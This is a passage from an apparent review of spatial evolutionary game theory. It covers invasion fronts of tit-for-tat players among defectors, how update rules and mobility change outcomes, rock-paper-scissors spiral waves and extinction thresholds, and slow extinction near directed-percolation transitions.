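A negative speed means that defectors advance. The width is the distance over which the share of tit-for-tat rises from 10% to 90%. Speeds are per generation of one match each, so they don't account for the extra time that longer matches take.

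### How large the first cluster must be

A front forms only if tit-for-tat starts in a large enough group. If it starts as a small hump surrounded by defectors, its players move out into the defectors' area faster than growth at the centre can replace them, and the hump disappears. For each a below one half, there is a borderline hump in which growth exactly balances these losses. A slightly larger hump expands into two fronts moving apart. The last column of the table gives the number of tit-for-tat players in the borderline hump, for a line with one player per site.

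The smallest of these numbers aren't believable. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors has nobody to cooperate with and always scores less than its neighbours. The equation represents that player as a low density spread over several sites, so it can raise its score by cooperating with itself.

In two dimensions a cluster needs more players to spread, because its front is curved. The front around a disc of radius R moves outward at roughly the straight-front speed minus D/R, so the disc shrinks if R is less than D divided by the straight-front speed. For three rounds this critical radius is about 17 sites, which is some 900 players. The estimate is accurate only when a is close to one half, and here the front is wider than the disc's radius, so the figures give little more than the order of magnitude.

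Much smaller clusters can spread on the grid than in the equation. With eight neighbours and the imitate-the-best rule, two adjacent tit-for-tat players can start to spread if matches last at least eight rounds. A 2×2 block can spread if matches last at least three rounds. At three rounds, each of its members scores 37 and the best-placed defectors score 32. At two rounds a 2×2 block fails, because its members score 23 and the best-placed defectors 24, but a 2×3 block can spread. Under this rule a defector who sees a slightly better score switches at once and with certainty. In the equation the same small advantage produces only slow growth, so wandering has time to dissolve the cluster. The critical size, and the chance that a random event ever produces a cluster that large, therefore depend on the imitation rule as well as the game.

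### Spatial dominance

In "The spatially dominant equilibrium of a game" (1999), Josef Hofbauer used the direction of the front to choose between equilibria. He called an equilibrium spatially dominant if it takes over the whole space whenever it initially holds a large enough region, whatever happens elsewhere. If two strategies each resist invasion and their players move equally fast, the one that earns more in a 50:50 mix is spatially dominant. Game theorists call this strategy risk-dominant. It doesn't necessarily give the higher payoff when everybody adopts it.

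Hutson and Vickers define dominance by the direction of the wave. They had strong numerical evidence that the dominant strategy is also the one that can grow from a local cluster, but expected this to be very hard to prove.

Their model also lets the two strategies move at different speeds. Take the payoff that a player loses by being the only one to deviate from strategy 1, and divide it by the corresponding loss for strategy 2. Strategy 1 advances if this ratio exceeds approximately

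$$\left(\frac{D_1}{D_2}\right)^{0.61},$$

an approximation that holds when neither strategy is more than twenty times as mobile as the other. Mobility is thus a handicap. For tit-for-tat against defectors the ratio of losses is 2n−4. In three-round matches it is 2, and the front reverses if tit-for-tat players are more than about 3.1 times as mobile as defectors. In ten-round matches the ratio is 16, and tit-for-tat advances even when it is twenty times as mobile. Hutson and Vickers joke that their result gives new meaning to the University of Sussex's motto, "Be still and know".

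In one example, the winning strategy has twice the loser's payoff margin and three times its mobility, which is only just enough to win. As the front approaches each place, the losing strategy first becomes more numerous there, then falls sharply. Anyone who observed one place only during that initial rise would pick the wrong winner.

All of this assumes that the total density of players stays nearly constant, so that one strategy can spread only by replacing the other. Hutson and Vickers say that their model isn't suitable for a population spreading into empty land. There, mobility would probably help at first, and an inferior strategy might arrive early and be replaced only later. The theory also doesn't cover Epstein's agents, because they leave empty sites when they die.

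### When movement changes the game

The calculations so far fix the number of rounds in advance. But tit-for-tat depends on meeting the same partner again, and a player who moves away may never do so. Most models pair players at random, which rules out repeated meetings in a large population. *The spatial struggle of tit-for-tat and defect* (Hutson and Vickers, 1995) starts from this problem and instead lets the densities of tit-for-tat players and defectors vary continuously in space.

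Ferriere and Michod (1996), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Spatially Heterogeneous Populations*, calculate the probability w that two players meet again from their movement, their death rate and the time between rounds. Their players live along a line. Cooperating costs a player c and gives its partner b. If both strategies are equally mobile, the condition on the direction of the front reduces to

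$$\frac{c}{b} < \frac{w}{2-w}.$$

In a well-mixed population, tit-for-tat resists a few defectors if c/b is below w. With w = 0.5, this means the cost must be below half the benefit, but a tit-for-tat front advances only if the cost is below a third of the benefit.

Ferriere and Michod found that tit-for-tat could invade only if the defectors were sufficiently mobile, even though mobility breaks up partnerships. The invaders usually had to be about as mobile as the defectors or more so. Tit-for-tat could invade over a wider range of mobilities when there were fewer deaths or less time between rounds. Invasion required less movement in denser populations.

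The proposed explanation uses a simpler model in which players only jump between cells. A tit-for-tat player who leaves the cluster is safe if it is paired with another player from the same cluster. For a cluster 20 cells long, the chance of this peaks at 0.20, when movement is very frequent. Mobile tit-for-tat players are also more likely to stay with a moving defector and retaliate. The model leaves out growth, so it makes the explanation plausible but does not show that these encounters drive the front.

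*Invading wave of cooperation in a spatial iterated prisoner's dilemma* (1995), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, reports that tit-for-tat can take over "even when originating from extreme rarity". This is compatible with a critical cluster size, because tit-for-tat players can be extremely rare in the population as a whole and still start close together.

The same theory allows the front to move on from tit-for-tat to more forgiving strategies. At the mobilities Ferriere and Michod chose, tit-for-tat, once common in a well-mixed population, resisted every rival whose moves depend, with some randomness, on the opponent's last move. Clusters of some of these rivals could still displace it, namely those that sometimes forgave a defection but were slightly less reliable in returning cooperation. In earlier simulations without space, generous strategies could replace tit-for-tat only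 when a third strategy was also present.

### Fronts under other decision rules

Hwang, Katsoulakis and Rey-Bellet (2013), in *Deterministic equations for stochastic spatial evolutionary games*, derive front equations from the players' decision rules instead of adding a movement term. The players stay in place, and each interacts with a large part of the population, with more weight on nearby players. As the population grows, the random process approaches an equation for the share of each strategy at each place.

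Under one rule, players usually choose the best reply to what others are doing and sometimes make mistakes. In a game with a = 1/3, the same balance point as three-round tit-for-tat, the better strategy's front crossed the whole space in about 7 or 8 time units. With 100,000 players, the equation should accurately approximate the random process for roughly 11 or 12 time units, so the random process would probably complete the change too. When players in the same game imitated each other instead, the change was slow, and regions with different strategies persisted side by side. The difference is entirely due to how players decide.

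The replacement rule can even reverse the direction. Durrett (2014), in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, proves results for infinite lattices of three or more dimensions, with payoffs that have only a small effect on reproduction. Under "birth-death" updating, successful players reproduce more often, and each offspring replaces a random neighbour. Under "death-birth" updating, players die at random, and the neighbours of the empty site compete to fill it in proportion to their success. When each strategy resists invasion, the one earning R against itself takes over if

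$$\sigma R + S > T + \sigma P.$$

Here σ is 1 under birth-death updating, which gives the usual condition a < 1/2. Under death-birth updating on a cubic lattice with six neighbours, σ is 7/5.

In two-round matches between tit-for-tat players and defectors, R, S, T and P are 6, 1, 6 and 2. Defectors win under birth-death updating. Under death-birth updating, the left side of the condition is 9.4 and the right side is 8.8, so tit-for-tat takes over from any start in which both strategies have positive density. With three or more rounds, tit-for-tat wins under both rules. In Durrett's Stag Hunt example, two stag hunters get 3 each and two hare hunters get 1 each. When a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 2. These payoffs make a exactly one half, so the simple equation predicts a front that stands still, but under death-birth updating stag hunters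 take over the whole lattice.

### Fronts on a square grid

In *Spatial invasion of cooperation*, Langer, Nowak and Hauert (2008) placed a few cooperators in a grid of defectors. When the invasion succeeded, cooperators and defectors quickly reached a local balance, and the mixed area then expanded evenly. The cooperators formed one growing cluster with specks of defectors inside it when payoffs were favourable, and spread as separate compact clusters when payoffs were harsher.

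Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010) compared the Prisoner's Dilemma with the Snowdrift game on a grid with eight neighbours, where players copied better-scoring neighbours with some probability. In both games, the number of cooperators grew with the square of time, as expected for a front moving outward at constant speed. In the Snowdrift game, harsh conditions again produced small branching clusters.

The simple equation has no such front for the Prisoner's Dilemma because it assumes that a cooperator and a defector at the same place face the same mix of opponents, so the defector always does better. It leaves out the extra cooperating neighbours that a cooperator has at the edge of a zone on a grid. Durrett's σ restores part of this effect.

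With eight neighbours and matches of two rounds, a tit-for-tat player on a straight edge scores 33 and the defector opposite scores 28, so the edge advances under imitate-the-best. It also advances if players revise one at a time. The first defector to switch raises the scores of the defectors beside it to 32, but they now have a tit-for-tat neighbour scoring 38, so they switch too.

| Rounds | Equation with equal mobility | Cubic lattice, birth-death | Cubic lattice, death-birth | Square grid, imitate-the-best, straight edge |
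|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defectors advance | defectors take over | defectors take over | stands still |
| 2 | defectors advance | defectors take over | tit-for-tat takes over | tit-for-tat advances |
| 3 or more | tit-for-tat advances | tit-for-tat takes over | tit-for-tat takes over | tit-for-tat advances |

Thus only the advance of tit-for-tat at three rounds or more doesn't depend on these choices. With a single round, tit-for-tat is just unconditional cooperation, and the front stands still on the square grid because front-row cooperators copy high scorers behind them, which is also why the rectangles freeze.

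A front's speed is less reliable than its direction. In the equation, the front moves about six times as fast with ten rounds as with three. Under simultaneous imitate-the-best, a straight edge moves one row per cycle in both cases, because only the ranking of the scores matters. A change in payoffs that crosses a break point can stop the edge.

A front can also stall on a grid without this kind of threshold. This can happen when each site holds a small population, players move only between neighbouring sites, and the growth term is the one for two strategies that each resist invasion. If movement is weak, too few invaders reach the next site to raise their share there above a, and the front stays pinned between two sites, although it would advance in the continuous equation. A rough calculation for a straight front, with D measured in squared sites, gives pinning when D/k is below about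 0.04 for a = 1/3 and below 0.001 for a = 1/17.

In the three-round example, D/k is about 17 and the front is 25 sites wide, so pinning is not a risk. It becomes one when selection is so strong that the front is narrower than the gap between sites. Fisher fronts can't be pinned this way, because the invader grows from any share, however small. Random births and deaths free pinned fronts, because enough invaders eventually cross by chance.

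### Three strategies and mistakes

*Diffusion and pattern formation in spatial games* (Champagne-Ruel, Zakaib-Bernier and Charbonneau, 2024) simulated unconditional cooperators, permanent defectors and tit-for-tat players on a 128×128 grid. Each player played 2,000 rounds with each of its eight neighbours, using the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, then copied its highest-scoring neighbour if that neighbour had scored more than it had. Players updated their strategies one at a time in random order, and each run lasted 500 iterations. In every round, each player had probability p of making the opposite of its intended move.

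When p was between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, fronts followed one another across the grid. Unconditional cooperators spread into tit-for-tat, defectors spread into the cooperators, and tit-for-tat spread into the defectors from behind.

Unconditional cooperation replaces tit-for-tat because players make mistakes. After one mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3 until another mistake occurs. An unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player return to cooperation almost at once. At p = 10⁻⁵ only about one match in 25 contains a mistake, but under imitate-the-best a slightly lower score is enough for a player to be replaced.

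Of the three fronts, only tit-for-tat's advance into defectors needs a cluster to start it. In a game of 2,000 rounds, tit-for-tat outscores defection once its share of the local population exceeds a = 1/3997, so nearly any pair of tit-for-tat players is enough. The other two fronts are Fisher waves.

These moving fronts appeared only in a limited range of error rates. With fewer mistakes, one or more strategies died out. With more mistakes, the fronts gave way to thin lines of defectors running through tit-for-tat, then to small clusters of unconditional cooperators ringed by defectors, and then to a mottled mixture of tit-for-tat and defectors. The fronts also did not appear in the smooth equations that Champagne-Ruel and colleagues built from the same three replacements. When all strategies were equally mobile, the differences between places faded, and the whole area oscillated together.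 At the replacement rates they chose, lasting fixed patterns appeared only if tit-for-tat was at least 4.5 times as mobile as unconditional cooperators.

They then let neighbours on the grid swap places, with p at 10⁻². More swapping produced larger patterns, and beyond a certain rate tit-for-tat filled the grid. That rate was much lower when tit-for-tat players moved often than when unconditional cooperators did. Mobility helped tit-for-tat here and in Ferriere and Michod's model, but hurt it in Hutson and Vickers's model with fixed payoffs. The three models move players in different ways. In a swap, one player's move also displaces another, so a highly mobile strategy mixes the whole grid as well as its own players.

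## Rotating waves among strategies that beat each other in a cycle

The three fronts in Champagne-Ruel and colleagues' simulations form a loop. Each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third, so no zone can last in one place. This is called cyclic dominance, and rock-paper-scissors has the same structure. The loop depended on mistakes in those simulations, but other modellers have produced such loops in other ways.

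### How a social dilemma becomes a cycle

Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Phase diagrams for three-strategy evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on regular graphs*, used a cost. A tit-for-tat player has to keep track of its opponents' moves and pays c per neighbour to do so. They assumed that players play many rounds before anyone changes strategy, so tit-for-tat's loss in its first round with a defector is too small to count. The payoffs per neighbour are then:

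| Player | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Defector | b | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 − c | −c | 1 − c |

A cooperator among tit-for-tat players earns c more per neighbour than they do, and a defector among cooperators earns b per neighbour while the cooperators earn 1. If a share u of a tit-for-tat player's neighbours also play tit-for-tat and the rest defect, it averages u − c per neighbour. The defectors earn nothing, so tit-for-tat beats them only when u exceeds c. In a well-mixed population, a few tit-for-tat players among defectors rarely meet each other, so they lose and the cycle is not completed. Clustering in space can raise u above c and complete the cycle. Szabó and Fáth describe this kind of effect when they write that spatial effects can themselves cause cyclic dominance.

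On a square lattice with four neighbours, under the Fermi rule with K = 0.1, all three strategies survived over the whole range of b if c was low enough. At b = 1.99, the upper limit on c was 0.468. Cooperators and defectors alone can coexist on this lattice only when b is barely above 1.

The limit on c rises with b. Higher temptation rewards defectors, but tit-for-tat gains from it, spreading at the defectors' expense. In such loops generally, rewarding one strategy helps the one that beats it. *Intransitivity and coexistence in four species cyclic games* (Lütz, Risau-Gusman and Arenzon, 2012) gives the balance point of a three-species loop in which one species succeeds in only half its attacks. That species and its prey each end up with 40% of the population, and its predator drops to 20%.

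Szabó, Antal and colleagues, in *Spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with three strategies and external constraints*, left out the cost of playing tit-for-tat, so cooperators and tit-for-tat players score the same and never copy one another. Instead, a player became an unconditional cooperator with probability p whenever it came up for revision. Tit-for-tat eliminated the defectors when p was zero, but when p was small and positive, unconditional cooperators built up inside the tit-for-tat zones and defectors spread through them. Forcing some players to cooperate therefore reduced cooperation overall. On a 512×512 lattice with b above 3/2, all three strategies persisted for p up to 0.133.

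When p was below about 0.03, runs from a random start could lose strategies. All three strategies survived if the modellers lowered p slowly to these values, so they attribute the losses to chance fluctuations on a finite lattice.

A cycle also arises if players can refuse to play. These "loners" receive a small fixed payoff, higher than that from mutual defection but lower than that from mutual cooperation. Loners do better than defectors who have nobody left to exploit, cooperators who find each other do better than loners, and defectors do better than cooperators. *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games* describes the same cycle in a game where players contribute to a common pool. When most players abstain, the remaining groups are small, and contributing becomes worthwhile again.

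Szabó and Hauert, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, found that loners, cooperators and defectors produce moving patterns on a square lattice. On random networks where every player has the same number of neighbours, their shares of the whole population oscillate instead. These oscillations die down, repeat or grow, depending on the temptation to defect. Szolnoki and colleagues saw the same contrast, with each strategy in turn holding almost the entire population at high b on a random network. On a lattice, distant regions are at different stages of the cycle, so their oscillations cancel out in the total. Random links connect any two players in a few steps, so the whole population can move through the cycle together.

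### From chasing to rotating

A zone of defectors advances where it borders cooperators and retreats where it borders tit-for-tat, so it travels across the lattice with a zone of tit-for-tat behind it. Rotation begins at points where three zones meet. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the zones lie in the order A, B, C anticlockwise round the point. A pushes into B, B into C and C into A, so all three borders turn anticlockwise. The outer parts of each border have further to travel on every turn, so they fall behind and the border winds into a spiral.

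Players on a line have no such meeting points. Frachebourg, Krapivsky and Ben-Naim, in *Spatial organization in cyclic Lotka-Volterra systems*, found that single-species zones on a line keep growing. Their typical size rises as time to the power 3/4 when sites update one at a time and as the square root of time when they update together. The order of updating changes how fast the zones grow, but under both orders a finite line must eventually become too short to hold all three species.

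### Compete, reproduce, swap

The best-known model of rotating waves contains no payoffs. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, wrote the loop directly into the rules for three species, A, B and C. Each site of a square lattice, whose edges wrap round, holds one individual or nothing. The program repeatedly picks an individual and one of its four nearest neighbours at random, and then one of three events:

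- Compete, at rate σ. If the individual's species beats the neighbour's, the neighbour dies and leaves an empty site.
- Reproduce, at rate μ. If the neighbouring site is empty, the individual puts a copy of itself there.
- Swap, at rate ε. The individual changes places with its neighbour, or moves into the neighbouring site if it is empty.

In one generation, every individual acts once on average. Killing and breeding are separate events here, so the winner doesn't automatically gain the loser's site. If A kills B, a neighbouring C, which beats A, may fill the gap.

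Reichenbach and colleagues define mobility as

$$M = \frac{2\varepsilon}{N},$$

where N is the number of sites. M is proportional to the share of the lattice that one individual explores per unit of time. A swap rate of 2.4 on a 400×400 lattice gives M = 3×10⁻⁵, and a swap rate of 6 on a 200×200 lattice gives M = 3×10⁻⁴.

At low mobility, entangled spirals filled the lattice and all three species survived. The spirals' wavelength, the distance from one arm to the next of the same species, is proportional to the square root of the mobility M, because the model's equations stay the same if M rises fourfold and all distances double. The wavelength was 0.21 of the lattice's side at M = 3×10⁻⁵ and 0.65 at M = 3×10⁻⁴, where a single pair of spirals, turning in opposite directions, nearly filled the lattice. When the wavelength reached about 0.8 of the side, the spirals no longer fitted and one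 species took over. Each species was equally likely to win.

With σ = μ = 1, this happened at a critical mobility of (4.5 ± 0.5)×10⁻⁴. By the definition of M, that is a swap rate of about 2.25 on a 100×100 lattice but 225 on a 1,000×1,000 one. At the same swap rate, two species can therefore die out on a small lattice while all three survive on a large one. The critical mobility changed with the rates of killing and breeding, but the critical wavelength of 0.8 did not. When breeding is much slower than killing, the critical mobility is proportional to the breeding rate.

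### Why coexistence ends, and when

Like other noisy models on a finite lattice, this one must eventually end with a single species. In a well-mixed population this happens fast. In a version without empty sites, where the winner immediately replaces the loser, the equations for a very large population show the three shares rising and falling in turn while their product stays constant. Every such cycle is equally stable, so a disturbed population does not return to its earlier cycle. In a finite population, chance moves the population from cycle to cycle until one species dies out. If A dies out first, no species is left that beats B, and B eliminates C.

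With empty sites, extinction comes sooner, because the equations themselves drive the population into wider and wider swings.

On a large lattice, regions go through the cycle at different times. A species that has vanished from one place is still common nearby and soon returns, so it goes extinct only if it vanishes everywhere at once. Mobility makes this more likely by synchronising distant regions.

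Reichenbach and colleagues therefore classified coexistence by how the waiting time until extinction, T, grows with the number of sites, N. They call coexistence stable if T grows faster than N, neutral if it grows in proportion to N, and unstable if it grows more slowly. To measure this, they started from random mixtures on lattices from 20×20 to 200×200 and let N generations pass, or 400 on the smallest lattice and 40,000 on the largest. They used 500 to 2,000 runs to calculate the probability that only one species was left. As the lattice grew, this probability fell towards zero below the critical mobility, even though coexistence had to last longer on larger lattices, and rose towards one above it. The transition between these outcomes was steeper on larger lattices, so the result is unlikely to come from any single lattice size.

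Coexistence described here as "stable" is still temporary. *Learning strategies for optimised fitness in a model of cyclic dominance (2025)* calls this kind of coexistence metastable and notes that the threshold is well defined only in the limit of large lattices.

Lütz and colleagues compared a lattice with a mixed population for four species that beat each other in a cycle, with extra contests between species opposite each other in the cycle. When the success rate of these extra contests was 0.31, the time to the first extinction grew exponentially with the number of sites on the lattice, but only logarithmically with size in a population whose members drew new neighbours at every step. At a success rate of 0.5, the growth was logarithmic in both cases. Local interaction can therefore greatly prolong coexistence, but not for every pattern of dominance.

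### Spirals without empty sites

Reichenbach and colleagues described their result as robust and independent of the details of the competition, but the loss of species at high mobility has proved more robust than the spirals.

Peltomäki and Alava (2008), in *Three- and four-state rock-paper-scissors games with diffusion*, compared the model with a version that has no empty sites. On 200×200 lattices they saw spirals only in the version with empty sites. The other had irregular patches that were larger at higher mobility but never organised into waves. In their mathematical explanation, spirals form only if small departures from an equal mixture of species grow. These departures grow when there are empty sites, but without empty sites the equal mixture is neutrally stable and the equation has no spiral solution of finite wavelength.

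Coexistence nevertheless ended at high mobility in both versions, and in both the critical swap rate rose in proportion to the number of sites. Spirals that outgrow the lattice therefore cannot be the general cause. Peltomäki and Alava propose a simpler one, that the lattice behaves like a mixed population when a chance fluctuation can spread across all of it before dying out. In the version without empty sites, a fluctuation lasts about 66 time units however fast individuals move, which puts the critical swap rate at about 0.0076 times the number of sites. This is close to the value in their simulations and more than ten times the critical rate with empty sites.

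In continuous space, spirals can form even when the number of individuals is fixed, which Peltomäki and Alava's reasoning would rule out. In *Spatial patterns and biodiversity in off-lattice simulations*, Avelino, Bazeia and colleagues (2017) scattered a fixed number of individuals over a square with a side of 1. An individual either moved a distance of 0.02 or replaced the closest prey within that distance. Spirals were prominent once this distance exceeded the typical spacing between neighbours, which happens at about 2,500 individuals.

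All three species survived 15,000 generations with far fewer, as long as there were more than about 230. Between these two numbers they coexisted without prominent spirals. Below 230, extinction within that time was almost certain.

Avelino, de Oliveira and Trintin (2021), in *Lotka-Volterra versus May-Leonard formulations of the spatial stochastic Rock-Paper-Scissors model*, then took the idea back to the lattice. With the usual neighbourhoods of four or eight sites, a lattice without empty sites forms patches with fuzzy borders instead of spirals. Spirals appeared when they let each individual attack the nearest prey within 13 sites. With empty sites, a reach of 10 gave spirals of nearly the same size. They conclude that the missing spirals were an artefact of the lattice, where an individual's reach is no longer than the spacing between sites.

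Avelino and colleagues also doubt an earlier explanation that attributed the spirals in one model to prey defending themselves collectively. They suspect that the predators' long reach in that model would have produced the spirals even without the defence.

Both results can be correct for their own models, because Peltomäki and Alava's equations assume that individuals compete only with others at the same point, which fails when individuals compete over long distances. Their claim that spirals require empty sites holds for contests between adjacent sites, but not for rock-paper-scissors competition in general.

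### When spirals break up

In Szczesny, Mobilia and Rucklidge (2014), *Characterization of spiraling patterns in spatial rock-paper-scissors games*, each lattice site is a well-mixed patch that holds many individuals. The winner of a contest either kills the loser and leaves a gap, or replaces it at once, and each kind of contest has its own rate. Individuals can also mutate from one species to another. With the killing and breeding rates both set to 1, the outcome depended on the rate of replacement:

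| Rate of replacement | Mutation rate 0.02 | Mutation rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | spirals collide and cancel out | spirals last for the whole run |
| 0.6 | stable spirals | stable spirals |
| 1.2 | arms distort and break into smaller spirals | the same |
| 1.8 | no spirals form | the same |

No coherent pattern formed at mutation rates above about 0.042. Where spirals cancelled out, the whole lattice ended up oscillating in unison. The last row fits Peltomäki and Alava's result, since a lattice without empty sites has only replacement.

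Mobilia, Rucklidge and Szczesny (2016), in *The Influence of Mobility Rate on Spiral Waves in Spatial Rock-Paper-Scissors Games*, showed that a finite grid can also hide spirals that the equations predict. They ran a case with stable spirals on 64×64 patches:

| Swap rate | Predicted wavelength, in patches | What the grid showed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000625 | 1 | clumps |
| 0.005625 | 3 | clumps |
| 0.64 | 32 | spirals |
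| 1.44 | 48 | nearly straight waves |

Each patch held up to 1,024 individuals, so chance did not cause the clumps. The grid was too coarse to show such small spirals and, at the other end of the mobility range, too small to fit large ones. Larger grids show spirals over a wider range of mobility. Mobilia and colleagues suggest that this may be why experiments on rock-paper-scissors competition among bacteria have not produced clear spirals.

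Mobilia and colleagues also returned to the 2007 rules, with killing only and no mutation, on 512×512 patches. At a swap rate of 0.4 the spirals were regular. At 0.2 and below, each spiral kept its shape for a few turns, but its arms broke up further out. Chance was again too weak to explain the breakup. They think the arms always break up under these rules, but at high mobility this happens beyond the edge of the grid. If so, the spirals in some published pictures look perfect partly because the grids were too small to show the breakup.

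### Unequal species and other checks

The 2007 model assumes that all species breed at the same rate, which is unlikely in nature. Peltomäki and Alava made one species breed slightly faster than the others, which changed neither the wavelength nor the critical mobility at which extinction sets in. *Co-existence in the two-dimensional May-Leonard model with random rates (2011)* let the rates vary randomly from place to place and found only a minor effect on coexistence. The spirals and the critical mobility are more sensitive to the form of the interactions. In *Modulating biodiversity through higher-order interactions and intraspecific competition in rock-paper-scissors dynamics (2026)*, interactions among more than two individuals made the spirals more compact and shifted the critical mobility.

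*GPU Acceleration for Faster Evolutionary Spatial Cyclic Game Systems* (Sinadjan, 2025) rewrote the 2007 model from scratch for graphics processors and reproduced its spirals on a 400×400 lattice at M = 3×10⁻⁵ and on a 600×600 lattice at M = 3×10⁻⁴. One version of the program covered the lattice in vertical stripes because the first numbers from its random-number generator were not random enough. When Sinadjan ran the generator for a while before using its output, the stripes disappeared and the expected zones returned.

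## Why losing strategies can take so long to vanish

Even the stable coexistence in rock-paper-scissors models is temporary on a finite grid. A losing strategy can also survive for a very long time before it vanishes, and in a run that stops early this looks the same as stable coexistence.

A losing strategy usually disappears quickly. On a uniform grid, its share falls by the same fraction in every unit of time, so a share that halves every 100 steps is down to about a thousandth of its starting value after 1,000. *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (Szabó and Borsos, 2015) describes three exceptions. Two occur on uniform grids, one near a threshold and the other while zones are still merging, and the third occurs on grids whose sites differ permanently.

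### Chance extinction from a stable mixture

Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, derived a formula for the average time a single newcomer's strategy takes to replace another in a well-mixed population of N players, counting only the cases where it succeeds. At each step one player reproduces, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring replaces a random player. N steps make a generation. The average time is the same whichever strategy is the newcomer, although the chances of success can differ enormously.

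If at least one strategy resists invasion by the other, the time for one to replace the other grows as N ln N steps, or ln N generations, where N is the population size. If each can invade the other, an infinite population would settle at a stable mixture, and in a finite one the replacement time grows exponentially with N. Two identical strategies lie between these cases and take exactly N − 1 generations.

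Their formulas give the times below for two sets of payoffs. In both, strategy B earns 3 against strategy A and 1 against itself. In the first set, A earns 5 against itself and 2 against B, so A always earns more than B. In the second, A earns 1 against itself and 4 against B, and the stable mixture is 60% A.

| Players | One strategy always ahead | Identical strategies | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
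| 20 | 10 generations | 19 | 106 |
| 50 | 14 | 49 | about 25,000 |
| 100 | 16 | 99 | over 400 million |

In a stable mixture of two strategies, one that falls below its usual share earns more than the other and recovers. It dies out only through a long series of chance events that go against the payoffs, and the series must be longer in a larger population. With these payoffs, each additional player lengthens the time to extinction by about 22%.

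The exponential law can be hard to see in small populations. If the first strategy earned 2.9 against itself instead of 1, the mixture would contain only 3% of the second strategy, which is less than one player in a population of 20. Antal and Scheuring found that as this payoff approaches 3, small populations can lose a strategy sooner than if the two strategies were identical, and the exponential growth appears only at larger N.

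The N ln N law also covers games where both strategies resist invasion, such as tit-for-tat against players who always defect. In these games a single newcomer in a large population almost never takes over, but when it does, the takeover is fast, because the payoffs favour the newcomers once they pass the tipping point.

### Colonies near an extinction threshold

On a lattice, a strategy can persist for a long time even when the payoffs favour its rival. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (Szabó and Tőke, 1998) models cooperators and defectors that update one at a time under the Fermi rule, with each player playing its four neighbours and itself. Cooperators died out once the temptation to defect, b, passed 1.847 at noise level K = 0.1, or 1.664 at K = 0.5. Without self-play, the thresholds on the same lattice are much lower, just above 1.

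Just below the threshold, the surviving cooperators live in scattered colonies. A colony gains and loses players at random along its edges, so it changes shape and wanders. It can split in two, merge with another colony or vanish. New colonies form only when existing ones split, so the share of cooperators stays steady as long as splitting makes up for the losses, which it barely does near the threshold.

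Rare defectors behave similarly at the other end of the coexistence range, where they form the same small drifting groups seen under the Fermi rule at low temptation. Szabó and Tőke call these groups "gangs".

In many other systems, activity also spreads locally and can die out but never restart. Physicists group them in a class called directed percolation, after a model of liquid seeping through a porous material in one direction. In the game, time corresponds to that direction, since a site can hold a cooperator only if it or a neighbour held one before. Members of the class have different thresholds but behave alike close to them. Szabó and Tőke cite a conjecture by Grassberger and Janssen that all models with one kind of activity and a single dead state belong to this class, apart from some with special symmetries. The game has two dead states, all cooperators and all defectors, but a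 range in which both strategies coexist separates them, so each threshold can be treated on its own.

Three quantities describe the approach to a threshold b_c on a two-dimensional lattice:

$$\rho \propto |b-b_c|^{0.583}, \qquad \tau \propto |b-b_c|^{-1.295}, \qquad \xi \propto |b-b_c|^{-0.733}.$$

The share of the rare strategy on the coexistence side of the threshold is ρ. The relaxation time τ is how long the effects of the starting state take to fade. The correlation length ξ is the distance over which the strategies at different sites are still related. *Universal scaling behavior of non-equilibrium phase transitions* tabulates the exponents for these quantities, and *Theory and Experiments for Disordered Elastic Manifolds, Depinning, Avalanches, and Sandpiles* (2021) gives almost identical values. Szabó and Tőke measured only the exponent for ρ. Near the cooperators' threshold, they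 found 0.56 ± 0.03 at K = 0.1 and 0.59 ± 0.03 at K = 0.5.

*Criticality and Griffiths phases in random games with quenched disorder* (Amaral and de Oliveira, 2021) gives b = 1.0356 as the threshold above which cooperators die out, without self-play and with K = 0.1. They die out at both b = 1.0456 and b = 1.0366, but the second value is ten times closer to the threshold, so the relaxation time τ is about 20 times longer and the correlation length ξ about 5.4 times greater. An equally accurate simulation then needs a lattice 5.4 times as wide and a run 20 times as long, or nearly 600 times as many updates. Coming ten times closer would lengthen τ by a factor of 54 on a line and about 13 on a three-dimensional lattice.

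Exactly at the threshold, the losing strategy's share falls as time to the power −0.45, so the decline has no single relaxation time. Each tenfold drop takes about 170 times as long as the whole decline before it. Amaral and de Oliveira started with 99% cooperators and measured a decay exponent of 0.46 ± 0.05. At slightly higher b the cooperators' share fell exponentially, and at slightly lower b it levelled off.

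They also started 1,000 runs with a single 3×3 block of cooperators among defectors. At the threshold, fewer and fewer runs had any cooperators left, but the average number of cooperators over all the runs grew slowly, as time to the power 0.24, because the few surviving colonies grew enough to make up for those that vanished.

These laws apply only close to a threshold, and how close depends on the noise. At K = 0.1, Szabó and Tőke saw no power law as defectors became rare, because the rates at which their gangs wander, divide and vanish change abruptly with b when noise is low. At K = 0.5, a power law also appeared as defectors became rare, with an exponent of 0.62 ± 0.05.

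### Zones that merge slowly

Even far from any threshold, a lattice can take very long to settle if it has divided into zones and neither strategy has an advantage at the borders between them. Szabó and Borsos treat such lattices as closely related to models of magnets. Their players usually choose the better reply to their current neighbours, with some noise, instead of copying anyone. In a Stag Hunt with S = T − 1, neither strategy gains ground along a straight border.

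A curved border does move. A player at the tip of a bulge has more neighbours playing the other strategy than its own, so it is likely to switch, and the bulge flattens. Small zones, whose borders curve sharply, disappear first, while large ones grow and their borders straighten. The typical distance between borders increases as the square root of time until it reaches the size of the lattice.

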